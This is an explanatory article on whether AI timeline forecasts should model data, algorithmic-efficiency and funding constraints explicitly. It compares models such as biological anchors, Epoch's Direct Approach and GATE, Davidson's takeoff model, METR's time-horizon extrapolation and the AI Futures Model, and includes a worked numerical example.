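# Should AI timeline forecasts model data, algorithmic-efficiency and funding limits explicitly?

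## What does it mean to model a bottleneck in an AI timeline forecast?

An AI timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined level of ability, such as doing all the programming at a leading AI company or outperforming human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Some forecasters rely on surveys, prediction markets or their own judgement. Others build quantitative models to project the inputs to AI development, especially computing power, and to estimate how much of those inputs is needed to reach that level.

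The inputs to AI progress may not keep growing as they have. Developers could run short of useful training data, researchers could exhaust the easier improvements to algorithms, and investors could stop paying for ever larger data centres. A forecaster can model such a bottleneck explicitly by giving it its own variable, equation or dated scenario, so that changing the constraint changes the forecast. Alternatively, the forecaster can treat it as background uncertainty, leaving it out of the model and allowing for it with a wider spread of dates or an unspecified chance of delay. Many forecasters also adjust their model's output by hand.

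Describing a distribution of dates takes more than one number. The median is the date by which the forecaster gives the milestone a 50% chance of arriving. The tails are the early and late ends, usually reported as the 10th and 90th percentiles. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published his forecast for what the group calls the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace all of a leading AI company's human programmers. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). His late tail is much longer than his early one, since the 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median and the 10th is only five years before it.

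Forecasts also depend on conditions. By November 2026 the same group had moved to much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expected that a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI able to replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company, would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This assumption excludes one possible cause of delay, so the date is not directly comparable with a forecast that averages over what governments and companies might do.

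### Effective compute and the time horizon

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on training a model. The same number of operations buys more ability each year, because researchers keep improving the training methods. Modellers combine the two trends in a single quantity, effective compute:

E_eff = A × C

Here C is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less training compute to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method can match last year's model with a third of the training compute, A has tripled. A model trained with the new method and the same amount of training compute as last year's model then has three times as much effective compute.

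Because A and C multiply, their logarithms add, so forecasters measure growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and add the two rates. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts growth at about 5x a year for the training compute of the most compute-intensive models and roughly 2x to 6x a year for algorithmic efficiency. That is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year for compute and 0.3 to 0.8 for efficiency.

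The range for efficiency is wide because nobody observes A directly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated its growth as a remainder. They worked out how fast effective compute must have risen to produce the observed growth in AI ability, then subtracted the growth in training compute. Their central estimate was about 3.5x a year, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2x to about 37x. The remainder includes everything that raises ability without raising C. Better training data therefore counts as algorithmic efficiency, so a shortage of data would appear as slower growth in A, even in a model with no variable for data.

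Effective compute measures an input, so a forecaster must also estimate how much of it the milestone needs. Earlier models used the human brain as a guide. Several recent ones use the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an evaluation organisation, describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page it updates as new models appear. METR estimates how long a human expert takes on each task in a collection. For each AI, it then fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the work is, not how long the AI runs.

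The required success rate greatly affects the horizon. Bengio and colleagues give a 2025 horizon of 2.5 hours at 50% success but only 20 to 30 minutes at 80%. The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and forecasters have relied heavily on that trend.

Equal proportional gains in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is thus much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The measured trend could therefore slow because AIs have reached a range where difficulty rises faster,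 even if compute, data and algorithms keep improving as before, and a forecaster could mistake this for a bottleneck. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The research equation

Multiplying A by C does not explain why A grows. Many models borrow their explanation from the economics of innovation, where Charles Jones proposed in 1995 a formula for the production of ideas. In the version that Whitfill and colleagues use, it reads:

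dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) E^λ

The left side is the gain in algorithmic efficiency per unit of time. E without a subscript is experiment compute, the computing power that a company uses to test research ideas rather than to train or serve its main models. λ and β are positive.

λ governs how much extra experimentation pays. With λ = 1, doubling experiment compute doubles the pace of improvement, and with λ = 0.5 it raises the pace by about 41%. A value below one is plausible because simultaneous efforts overlap. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* has a similar term for researchers, the "stepping on toes effect", under which each additional person working in parallel adds less.

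β governs how fast ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A makes its role plainer: the proportional growth rate of A varies with E^λ / A^β. Suppose β = 1 and experiment compute stays constant. Once efficiency has doubled, its growth rate has halved, and after another doubling it has halved again. Progress continues, but ever more slowly, unless the company keeps adding experiment compute.

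The long-run result follows from the same fraction. The growth rate of A holds steady only when the top and bottom of E^λ / A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of E equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranged:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If efficiency grows faster than this rate, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows until the two grow at the same rate again. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this adjustment has a half-life of months if compute keeps growing at its past rate, and somewhat longer in a slowdown. They cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. At that value, a tenfold rise in experiment compute eventually goes with about a ninefold rise in efficiency.

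A shortage of money can therefore slow the growth of effective compute in two ways. It slows C directly, and it slows E, which in turn slows A. Under some added assumptions, Whitfill and colleagues also derive that the time horizon grows in proportion to compute. Their equation omits research labour, whether human or AI, so it rules out by assumption a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software ever faster without any growth in computing hardware. Other models include labour alongside experiment compute, so choosing an equation means taking a view on which bottlenecks limit progress.

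### Four places to put a constraint

A forecaster who expects some input to run short can build that expectation into the model's equations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, has a module that links investment in AI to the stock of effective compute, and a feedback loop through which economic growth affects investment. Lower investment in the model reduces effective compute and delays the milestone, without any further decision by the forecaster. But someone has to choose the functional form and the parameter values. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its own model's parameters are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

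A dated scenario with a probability requires less modelling. The forecaster might suppose that investment growth halves in two years' time, give that a 30% chance, run the model with and without it, and weight the results. Published scenarios often omit the weighting. Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios that the OECD developed for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Causes of the stall include diminishing returns from larger training runs, limited access to computing resources and a sharp drop in investment. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but assigns them no probabilities, so readers cannot compute a median from them.

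The same chapter reports a pilot study in which forecasters did give a probability, though for an acceleration rather than a bottleneck. They estimated the chance that, in the next few years, AI would advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with strong records. A modeller could put either number directly into a weighted forecast, and the choice would change the forecast's tails.

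In judgemental adjustment, the forecaster changes the model's output after it has run. Lifland's December 2025 model, with his own parameters, gave a median of late 2030 for the Automated Coder, and he moved it to mid-2032. His main reasons were unknown limitations and mistakes in the model, and possible data bottlenecks, which the model did not represent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* acknowledges that the equations implicitly treated progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data properly would lengthen the timeline a bit.

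The remaining option is to widen the forecast's spread. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland's colleague, pushed his model's dates back by one year and then increased the uncertainty in both directions. He left, for example, a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do almost everything) would still not exist in 2050. He did not tie the extra uncertainty to a particular shortage of data, ideas or money. Forecasters can combine these treatments, and both men started from equations that already included projections of compute and labour.

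### A worked example

The growth rates in this example are illustrative. Suppose that training compute grows 3.6x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3.0x. In orders of magnitude that is 0.56 plus 0.48, or about 1.03 a year. Suppose also that the milestone needs 5 orders of magnitude more effective compute than today's best models have. It then arrives in 5 / 1.03, or 4.8 years. (The growth rates that Bengio and colleagues report would give between 3.4 and 5.0 years, depending on where efficiency falls in its range.)

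Now suppose compute growth halves after year 2, from 0.56 to 0.28 orders of magnitude a year (from about 3.6x to 1.9x). The first two years cover 2.07 of the 5 orders of magnitude, and the remaining 2.93 take another 3.9 years at the new combined rate of 0.76 a year. If efficiency growth also halves after year 2, the combined rate drops to 0.52 and the remainder takes 5.7 years.

| Case | Growth after year 2 (orders of magnitude a year) | Arrival (years from now) |
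|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 1.03 | 4.8 |
| Compute growth halves | 0.76 | 5.9 |
| Compute and efficiency growth both halve | 0.52 | 7.7 |

The research equation accounts for the difference between 5.9 and 7.7 years. A forecaster who extrapolates efficiency as a separate trend will conclude that a compute slowdown adds about one year. If efficiency instead follows experiment compute, and experiment compute slows along with training compute, then halving compute growth also halves efficiency growth, and the slowdown adds nearly three years. (The illustrative rates imply a λ/β of about 0.86, not far from the estimate for OpenAI.) In practice, efficiency would take some months to slow down, so the true figure would be slightly under 7.7 years.

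The table doesn't include the probability of a slowdown. If the double slowdown has a 30% probability and the smooth path has the other 70%, the median stays at 4.8 years, because more than half of the probability is still on the smooth path. The mean rises by about 0.85 years, to 5.7, and the 90th percentile rises from 4.8 to 7.7. An explicit constraint can therefore change the tail of a forecast without changing the median, and a reader who compared only the medians would think that the constraint made no difference. If the probability of the double slowdown rises above 50%, the median jumps from 4.8 to 7.7 years.

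Real forecasts shift less abruptly because the arrival date is uncertain even without a slowdown. If the date on each path follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years, the same 30% chance of a slowdown now moves even the median, by 0.7 years, though the 90th percentile still moves further, by 1.6 years.

A forecaster who adds 0.85 years by hand to the 4.8-year date matches the mean of the weighted forecast, but puts both the median and the 90th percentile at 5.7 years. Compared with the weighted forecast, the median is too late and the 90th percentile is two years too early. Widening the spread captures the tail better. If total growth is 1.03 orders of magnitude a year, plus or minus 0.5, arrival takes 3.3 years in the fast case and 9.4 in the slow case. The late side stretches further even though the uncertainty about growth is symmetrical, because arrival time is distance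 divided by speed. A wide enough spread can therefore cover the delay from a funding slump without modelling funding explicitly. But if investment keeps growing well past year 2, a forecaster who modelled the slump as a dated scenario can lower its 30% probability and knows how far to bring in the late tail, while one who used a wide spread has to decide afresh how much of it reflected uncertainty about funding.

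## Which constraints did forecasting models include before 2026?

Between 2020 and 2025, researchers published four influential models that forecast AI progress from computing power. All four have an explicit term for funding and a limit on how far algorithms can improve, but none has a term for the supply of training data. They differ most in how they handle funding, since the author of the earliest model set the path of spending in advance, while the latest model's equations determine it.

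### Spending in the biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report that became known as biological anchors. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, was 2050. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, the report has probably had a major influence on the views of many AI safety researchers. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that studies trends in AI.)

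Cotra combined four inputs:

- the training compute that a transformative model would need with 2020's algorithms
- the rate at which better algorithms reduce that requirement
- the price of compute
- the largest sum that a developer would spend on one training run

Transformative AI becomes feasible once a developer can afford the compute it requires. Nobody knew how much that was, so Cotra spread her probability over six hypotheses. One of the lowest starts from the computation a human brain performs while growing up, and the highest starts from the computation evolution performed in producing humans. *GATE* borrows her numbers, using 10^36.5 operations as a rough central estimate and a range of 10^33 to 10^41.

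Cotra's spending path starts at $1 billion for the largest training run in 2025 and doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the output of the largest national economy, which grows by 3% a year. With US output at about $21 trillion in 2020, spending would reach that ceiling of roughly $400 billion in the early 2040s. Cotra had some grounds for projecting steady growth. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, computing power had risen at a constant rate for many years, and planned data centres looked likely to continue the trend.

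The forecast depends heavily on this path. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, an essay about the report, breaks down the 30-year growth in effective compute available to the largest project under the evolution hypothesis. The total is about 13 orders of magnitude: 3.5 from better algorithms, 3.5 from cheaper compute and 6 from higher spending. About half of the spending contribution comes from an increase from $1 million in 2020 to $1 billion in 2025.

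If spending had instead stayed at $1 billion after 2025, the total for 2050 would be about 3 orders of magnitude lower. Algorithms and cheaper hardware together add about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, so they would need about 13 more years to make up the difference. Giving funding its own term is useful mainly because a reader who doubts the spending path can work out the effect of a different one directly.

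Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed to train a transformative model about every two and a half years. She knew that the compute needed to match an early image classifier had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, but she chose a slower rate because researchers could work directly on an image benchmark, whereas nobody could yet train a transformative model and try to reduce its compute. (*GATE* puts the halving time at about one year.) She also gave each hypothesis its own ceiling on the total improvement possible by 2100. Separate ceilings make sense because a hypothesis that starts from the whole of evolution leaves much more waste for better algorithms to remove than one that starts from a single human lifetime.

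Data affects the forecast only through the compute requirement. In three of the hypotheses, Cotra estimated how many examples a network of a given size must learn from and how much experience each example involves, then converted the total into operations. If learning takes more examples, the compute requirement rises and the forecast date gets later, but the model puts no limit on the supply of examples. The report discusses whether training data or training environments (simulated surroundings in which an AI acts and learns) could become a bottleneck, but her spreadsheet has no input for either.

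Some readers thought that environments deserved more attention, especially under the evolution hypothesis, where they would have to stand in for the natural world. According to one reply in the forum discussion *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's report*, if simulating the creatures' neurons takes 10^25 operations per simulated second, a developer can use another 4 × 10^24 to simulate their surroundings without much affecting the result. That would raise the compute requirement by 40%, or 0.15 orders of magnitude, in a forecast whose range of requirements covers eight orders of magnitude. The reply deals well with the compute needed to run environments, provided that 4 × 10^24 operations per simulated second is enough, but it doesn't cover the work of designing environments that teach useful skills, which takes people and time as well as compute.

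### Separate ceilings in the Direct Approach

In 2023 Epoch AI published an interactive model that keeps Cotra's structure but drops the biological comparisons. It estimates the compute requirement with the Direct Approach, which relies on a scaling law. This equation predicts a language model's error from the model's size and the amount of text it trains on. Epoch extrapolated the law to the point where a human judge would need to read a long passage to tell the AI's writing from an expert's. The default length is between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a range Epoch based on the length of a scientific paper. Epoch then lowered the resulting requirements, because the method gives an upper bound and developers may find a method that needs less compute than imitating human writing.

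The scaling law includes the amount of training text, so data again affects the requirement, but the forecast sets no limit on the supply. The law came from models trained on internet text, while the milestone is scientific work. Epoch acknowledges this mismatch and calls its parameter values highly speculative.

The rest of the model is a simulation that runs many times, drawing growth rates and ceilings at random each time. For every year, it multiplies algorithmic efficiency, spending on the largest training run, and operations per dollar. Transformative AI arrives in the first year the product exceeds the requirement.

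Epoch added a ceiling on spending because training budgets were growing much faster than the world economy and would eventually exceed it if the trend continued. The ceiling is a share of world output, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%. At the 2023 size of the economy that is roughly $16 billion to $1.7 trillion, a hundredfold range that reflects how little evidence there was. Below the ceiling, spending starts from an estimated $61 million in 2023. (Epoch's main text has it growing by 146% to 246% a year, but the technical appendix still uses an earlier range of about 34% to 91%.)

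Epoch estimated the rate of algorithmic progress by multiplying the measured rate in computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, by a factor for how well that rate carries over to more general models. Both this factor and the ceiling on total improvement came from a poll of Epoch's staff. The median ceiling was about 5 orders of magnitude.

The same formula applies the ceilings to spending and to algorithmic efficiency:

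capped value = L × (1 − e^(−v/L))

Here v is the value the trend would give without a ceiling, and L is the ceiling. When v is 1% of L, the capped value is only half a percent below v. When v equals L, the capped value is 63% of L. An exponentially growing input is far below its ceiling for most of its history, so it follows the old trend almost exactly and then slows within a few years. At 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, algorithmic efficiency would not approach the median ceiling until the second half of the 2030s.

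The model's median date is 2029, well before that, so the algorithmic ceiling has little effect on the date in a typical run and matters mainly in the late tail. The 90th percentile is 2084, and 9% of the probability falls after 2100. In the slowest runs, algorithms eventually stop improving and spending can grow only as fast as the world economy.

Epoch sampled the inputs independently, so an early stall in spending doesn't slow algorithmic progress in the model. If research depends on compute, the model therefore understates the delay from a funding shortage. Epoch also warned that models that extrapolate inputs can err in the other direction, by overstating the chance of very long timelines. One plausible reason is that fixing the trends in advance leaves out the ways useful AI attracts more investment and helps with research. Epoch presented the results as an illustration of what a well-informed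 extrapolation predicts, not as its authors' overall view.

### Automated research in the Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, includes those effects. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where users can run it. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could do all of them. His best guess was that AI that could do all of them would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI that could do 20%.

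At the constant rates used in the worked example above, developers would cover that distance in 3.9 years. In Davidson's model, the growth rate changes along the way. AI that can do some research tasks adds to the labour available for improving chips and algorithms. These improvements raise effective compute, which lets developers train AI that can do more of the tasks and so adds more research labour. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, Davidson combined biological anchors with economists' models of automation, including one by Aghion, Jones and Jones.

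One limit on algorithms is diminishing returns, as in the research equation. Automation counteracts this by supplying more research effort, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. Modellers express this as the returns to research, the percentage gain in efficiency for each 1% of additional cumulative effort. If effort grows in proportion to efficiency, efficiency growth speeds up when returns are above 1 and slows down when they are below 1. *GATE* reports that Davidson estimated returns of about 5.2 for hardware, from data on graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. At that value, 10% more cumulative effort yields about 64% more computation per dollar.

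The other limit is a ceiling on total efficiency, for which Davidson used the human brain as a guide. Cotra estimated that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in the first 30 years of life. Davidson's median requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task was 10^36 operations, so efficiency could improve by up to 12 orders of magnitude by this comparison. Because the ceiling is so high, diminishing returns are the constraint that matters in most simulations.

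Funding in the model also depends on progress. Investment grows slowly until AI can do enough work to attract investors' attention, then faster until it reaches a limit. A slow start therefore reduces the available hardware and also delays the automation that would have sped up research. The model has no separate variable for data, so a user who expects a data shortage has to raise the compute requirement or lower the returns to software research, and has to estimate the size of that adjustment outside the model.

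### Investment as a choice in GATE

*GATE*, which Epoch released in 2025, has no preset path for spending. A hypothetical planner divides the world's output each year between consumption and four kinds of investment: ordinary capital, AI hardware, hardware research and software research. The planner chooses the division that maximises

∫ e^(−(r−n)t) u(c) dt

In this formula, c is consumption per person at time t, and u converts consumption into well-being, with each extra dollar adding less than the one before. The planner discounts the future at rate r, 5% a year by default, and n is population growth. Investment reduces consumption now but makes automation arrive sooner, which makes everyone richer later. The planner invests until another dollar would do more good if consumed.

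A separate equation gives the cost of adding AI hardware:

I = (Q / (χaH)) × [(1 + aiH/Q)^χ − 1]

I is what the planner pays for new hardware, and i is what that hardware would cost if producers could expand without strain. Q is the existing stock of compute, and H is the number of operations a year that a dollar of hardware performs, so iH/Q is the year's addition as a share of the stock. By default, a is 2 years and χ is 4. With those values, adding 10% to the stock costs 1.3 times i, adding 50% costs 3.75 times i, and adding 100% costs ten times i. About 30% of the stock also fails or becomes obsolete each year, so adding 100% increases the stock by only about 70%.

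Epoch justified such steep costs by the difficulty of expanding the chip supply chain, citing data on 635 chip factories that took between 1.6 and 2.2 years from the start of construction to production. Supplier capacity therefore limits spending in the model, which does not include lenders, shareholders or credit crunches.

The planner invests far more than investors actually did. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the model's optimal AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, compared with $500 billion for OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest commitments of the time. They suggest several explanations, including benefits that AI companies cannot capture, expected regulation and mistakes in the model, without settling on one. An explicit funding term makes this discrepancy visible, but the default dates still depend on a level of investment far above any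 that has been made.

#### Physical and algorithmic ceilings

Hardware efficiency in *GATE* starts at 10^18 operations a year per dollar and cannot exceed 10^23. Epoch derived the maximum from the estimated physical limit on the energy efficiency of today's type of chip, assuming that electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour and that hardware lasts ten years. *GATE* separately limits the world's total compute because of heat, allowing computing to use no more than 1% of the energy that the Earth radiates in a year.

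The ceiling on software efficiency has much weaker support. Epoch considered the theoretical minimum compute for an image-recognition task, which suggests room for 10 orders of magnitude of improvement, and Davidson's comparison with the brain, which suggests 12. It also noted that algorithms had become about 4 orders of magnitude more efficient since 2014 and thought another 4 were more likely than not. The default is close to this last figure, though the paper gives it as 10^4 in a table and 10^5 in the text. Epoch calls the parameter highly speculative and lets users set it anywhere from 50 to 10^8.

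In *GATE*, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left before the ceiling, so growth has fallen by half at the midpoint. Epoch's starting rate for software is 70% a year, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. If nothing else changed, a gain of 2 orders of magnitude would take 6.6 years without a ceiling and 9.1 years with a ceiling at 10^4. The same ceiling would cause almost no delay at that point under the formula in Epoch's 2023 model, so two models with the same ceiling can produce dates that are years apart.

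*GATE* also ties algorithmic progress to money by using dollars as the input to software research. Unlike Davidson's model, it does not track AI researchers separately. Its default values imply that a tenfold rise in research spending eventually raises software efficiency by about 2.7 times. Potlogea and Ho say that a software intelligence explosion, as usually described, cannot happen in the model.

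#### Why GATE leaves out data

The paper omits data from its model, arguing that few factors rival compute, adjusted for better software, in predicting AI progress, and that a data term would complicate the model. It acknowledges that this omission could make the forecasts too optimistic, particularly for tasks that AI must learn through physical experiment, where data is expensive. In Epoch AI's documentation, higher-quality data counts as an improvement in software efficiency. A user could therefore represent a data shortage by lowering the returns to software research, but the model doesn't include an estimate of how much to lower them.

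#### The investor-uncertainty option

By default, the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task. With an optional add-on, the user instead lists several possible limits on automation and gives each a probability, and the planner maximises expected well-being across them. The planner cannot distinguish between the possibilities until AI passes one of the limits, and then rules that limit out.

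In the documentation's example, investors put a 50% chance on AI stopping at half of all tasks, 30% on it stopping at 80%, and 20% on full automation. Once AI passes the halfway mark, the other two probabilities become 55% and 45%, although the paper's formula rescales them in proportion, which would give 60% and 40%. Investment is lower at first because investors see a 50% chance of an outcome that would waste much of it.

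Potlogea and Ho tested a version of the model in which investors see a 50% chance that AI never automates more than 30% of tasks. It also included a second add-on, the R&D wedge, which makes research spending less productive to represent benefits that go to other companies. Together, the two changes cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%. The wedge alone barely changed the figure, so investor uncertainty probably accounts for most of the drop, though they give no result for uncertainty by itself.

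With a third add-on that prevents workers from moving to tasks AI cannot yet do, the world economy still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth passes 30% a year at around full automation. Potlogea and Ho report the effects on spending and growth, but not how many years the add-ons delay automation. *GATE* projects that, even with modest returns to research, the world can assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

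The add-on covers only one kind of funding problem. The simulation always sets the true limit to the highest one on the user's list, whatever investors believe. If that limit is full automation, investors' caution delays a technology that would have worked, and withdrawing never turns out to be the right decision. The add-on also cannot represent a credit shortage unrelated to AI's prospects.

Epoch left all three add-ons off by default to see what the basic growth model implied. Potlogea and Ho also argue that the more bottlenecks modellers add to moderate a surprising result, the harder it is to tell whether they are simply producing the answer they wanted. That worry is reasonable when the modellers know which way the result looks wrong, as with *GATE*'s investment figures. Leaving a bottleneck out carries a similar risk, since it amounts to assuming that the bottleneck has no effect,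 which few forecasters believe.

### Extrapolation against the calendar

METR's 2025 forecast needs none of this machinery. It plots the time horizon of successive AIs against their release dates, fits a straight line on a logarithmic scale and extends it:

horizon = starting horizon × 2^(months elapsed / doubling time)

AI's time horizon would have to double six times to grow from 2.5 hours to a month of full-time work (about 167 hours), which would take three and a half years at seven months per doubling. METR's extrapolation had AI reaching a month between late 2028 and early 2031.

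The formula has no terms for compute, algorithms, data or money. The trend reflects the constraints in force while METR measured it, and the forecast holds if their combined effect stays the same. The method is hard to tune towards a preferred answer because it has only two parameters, both taken from observation. But a forecaster who expects investment to slow in 2028 can only account for that by changing the doubling time. Lengthening it from seven months to ten delays the forecast date of the one-month horizon by a year and a half, and the forecaster needs some other model to justify choosing ten.

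In the table, "implicit" means that a constraint can affect the forecast only as part of another quantity in the model, with no term of its own. METR's row could arguably be "implicit" throughout, since past constraints shaped the trend, but "absent" fits better because no quantity in the formula corresponds to any of the constraints.

| Model | Data | Algorithmic limits | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
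| Biological anchors (2020) | Implicit (in the compute requirement) | Explicit (a ceiling for each hypothesis) | Explicit (preset path up to 1% of national output) |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Implicit (in the compute requirement) | Explicit (a ceiling drawn at random) | Explicit (trend with a ceiling tied to world output) |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Implicit (in the requirement and the quality of algorithms) | Explicit (diminishing returns and a ceiling) | Explicit (responds to AI progress) |
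| GATE (2025) | Implicit (in software efficiency) | Explicit (diminishing returns and a ceiling) | Explicit (chosen inside the model) |
| METR's extrapolation (2025) | Absent | Absent | Absent |

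## How does the AI Futures Model divide constraints between equations and judgement?

The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model starts from METR's time-horizon trend but relates the horizon to effective compute instead of calendar time. A slowdown in compute or research therefore makes the forecast horizon grow more slowly, an effect that METR's two-parameter formula cannot account for. The project wrote several constraints into its equations and left others, including the supply of data, to each forecaster's judgement.

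### From chips and researchers to effective compute

The model simulates the leading AI company. It takes the company's computing power and human workforce over time as given, and splits the computing power in fixed proportions between training, experiments and running AI coders. A reader who had talked to the modellers set out the remaining equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*.

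Human and AI coders together supply coding labour, and the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Coding labour and experiment compute then determine experiment throughput, X, which is roughly how much experimenting the company gets done:

X = [α(E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

E is experiment compute, L is coding labour, and α, between 0 and 1, weights the two. The exponents 0.65 and 0.5 give both inputs diminishing returns, so ten times the experiment compute counts as only about 4.5 times as much, and ten times the coding labour as about 3.2 times. The median estimate of ρ is −0.155. Because ρ is negative, neither input can fully replace the other. As L grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and X levels off at a fixed multiple of E^0.65.

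How high it levels off is very uncertain. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labour would speed up research by about 15 times in the model. The project's 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times, so the equations include this bottleneck, but its strength is uncertain by a factor of about 100.

Throughput multiplied by research taste, T, gives research effort. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, and a company that doubles its taste gets twice as much out of each experiment. Effort accumulates over the years into a research stock, S, which determines algorithmic efficiency, A:

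dS/dt = T × X

A ∝ S^(1/β)

Raising efficiency by one order of magnitude takes β orders of magnitude more research stock. If β were 2, for instance, a tenfold gain in efficiency would need a hundredfold larger stock. Differentiating the second line and substituting the first gives

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × T × X

This is the same research equation, but it uses research effort instead of experiment compute alone. Whitfill and colleagues left out labour, which enters here through X, and AI can also contribute to T. Higher efficiency raises effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding and improves its taste, so progress feeds back into research.

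Lifland and his colleagues chose β by running the simulation from a past year (2012 or 2015, he thought) and fitting it to the progress that followed. He told AXRP that earlier modellers had tended to take the value from similar fields or estimate it crudely.

### The level an Automated Coder needs

The equations so far project effective compute but don't determine how much of it an Automated Coder requires. To estimate that, the project went back to METR's time-horizon trend, used the model to convert each date on it into a level of effective compute, and extended the trend to the horizon that an Automated Coder would need. Lifland put that horizon at about 130 years of human work, though one reader thought even three years was far more than necessary.

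This disagreement matters less than it seems to, because of another assumption. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of the time horizon takes less additional effective compute than the one before. If the next doubling takes q orders of magnitude, and each later one takes d times as much as its predecessor, then n doublings take

q × (1 − d^n) / (1 − d)

If the horizon starts at 30 minutes and a working year has 2,000 hours, a three-year horizon is 13.6 doublings away and a 130-year horizon is 19. If every doubling requires the same amount, q, the totals are 13.6q and 19q. With d = 0.9, which Lifland used in his earlier model, they fall to 7.6q and 8.6q, so moving from three years to 130 adds only 1q. Even an infinite horizon would require only 10q.

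Lifland told AXRP that he puts about 90% probability on doublings getting easier, because he expects AI to eventually beat humans at tasks of any length. He set the rate partly from his intuitions about how hard the various jumps are and partly from the past trend. When Kokotajlo assumed equally hard doublings instead and kept his other parameters unchanged, the Automated Coder moved from 2029 to 2034. A judgement about the shape of one curve, which has nothing directly to do with data, algorithms or money, therefore shifted his forecast by five years. A forecast can depend heavily on judgement even when every step is an equation, because the judgement enters the model as a number.

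### Slower growth in compute and labour

Lifland expects growth in both input series to slow. He told AXRP that AI companies cannot keep raising investment and chip purchases at the recent rate for many years, and that they cannot keep multiplying their research staff either. He thought Anthropic's research staff was perhaps tripling each year. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also lists energy and recruitment among the likely limits.

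The AI Futures Model has no separate variable for funding. Funding is one of several factors behind the compute series, so a user who expects investors to cut back in 2028 has to redraw that series by hand. In this respect the model is more like Cotra's, with its preset spending path, than Davidson's or *GATE*, where investment responds to progress. A preset series also goes out of date. Brendan Halstead, another of the project's forecasters, noted in August 2026 that nobody had updated the inputs since December, although he had come to expect more spending on AI infrastructure.

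The slowdown affects the late tail of the forecast most. Suppose effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year for five years, then by half an order of magnitude a year. A milestone that needs 5 orders of magnitude arrives in five years with or without the slowdown, but one that needs 10 arrives in fifteen years instead of ten. Forecasters don't know which requirement is right, so slower growth pushes back only the later dates in their forecasts. The AI Futures Project gave a reader this explanation for the skew in its forecasts, and Lifland said his dates would be significantly earlier if the inputs kept growing at their present pace.

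One commenter on the December post doubted that the inputs belonged in the forecast, arguing that until AI comes close to automating coding, a straight line over time should predict better than a model with an investment slowdown. The commenter cited Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which the calendar year fitted slightly better than cumulative investment did up to 2010. Another commenter replied with a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did.

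Neither comparison helps much here, because production and investment mostly grew exponentially in these cases and the two rules made nearly the same predictions. Their predictions differ when investment departs from its trend, which is the case that matters to a forecaster worried about funding. The first commenter expected investment to fit better after 2010, but suspected that investors had slowed down because Moore's law was ending, rather than the reverse.

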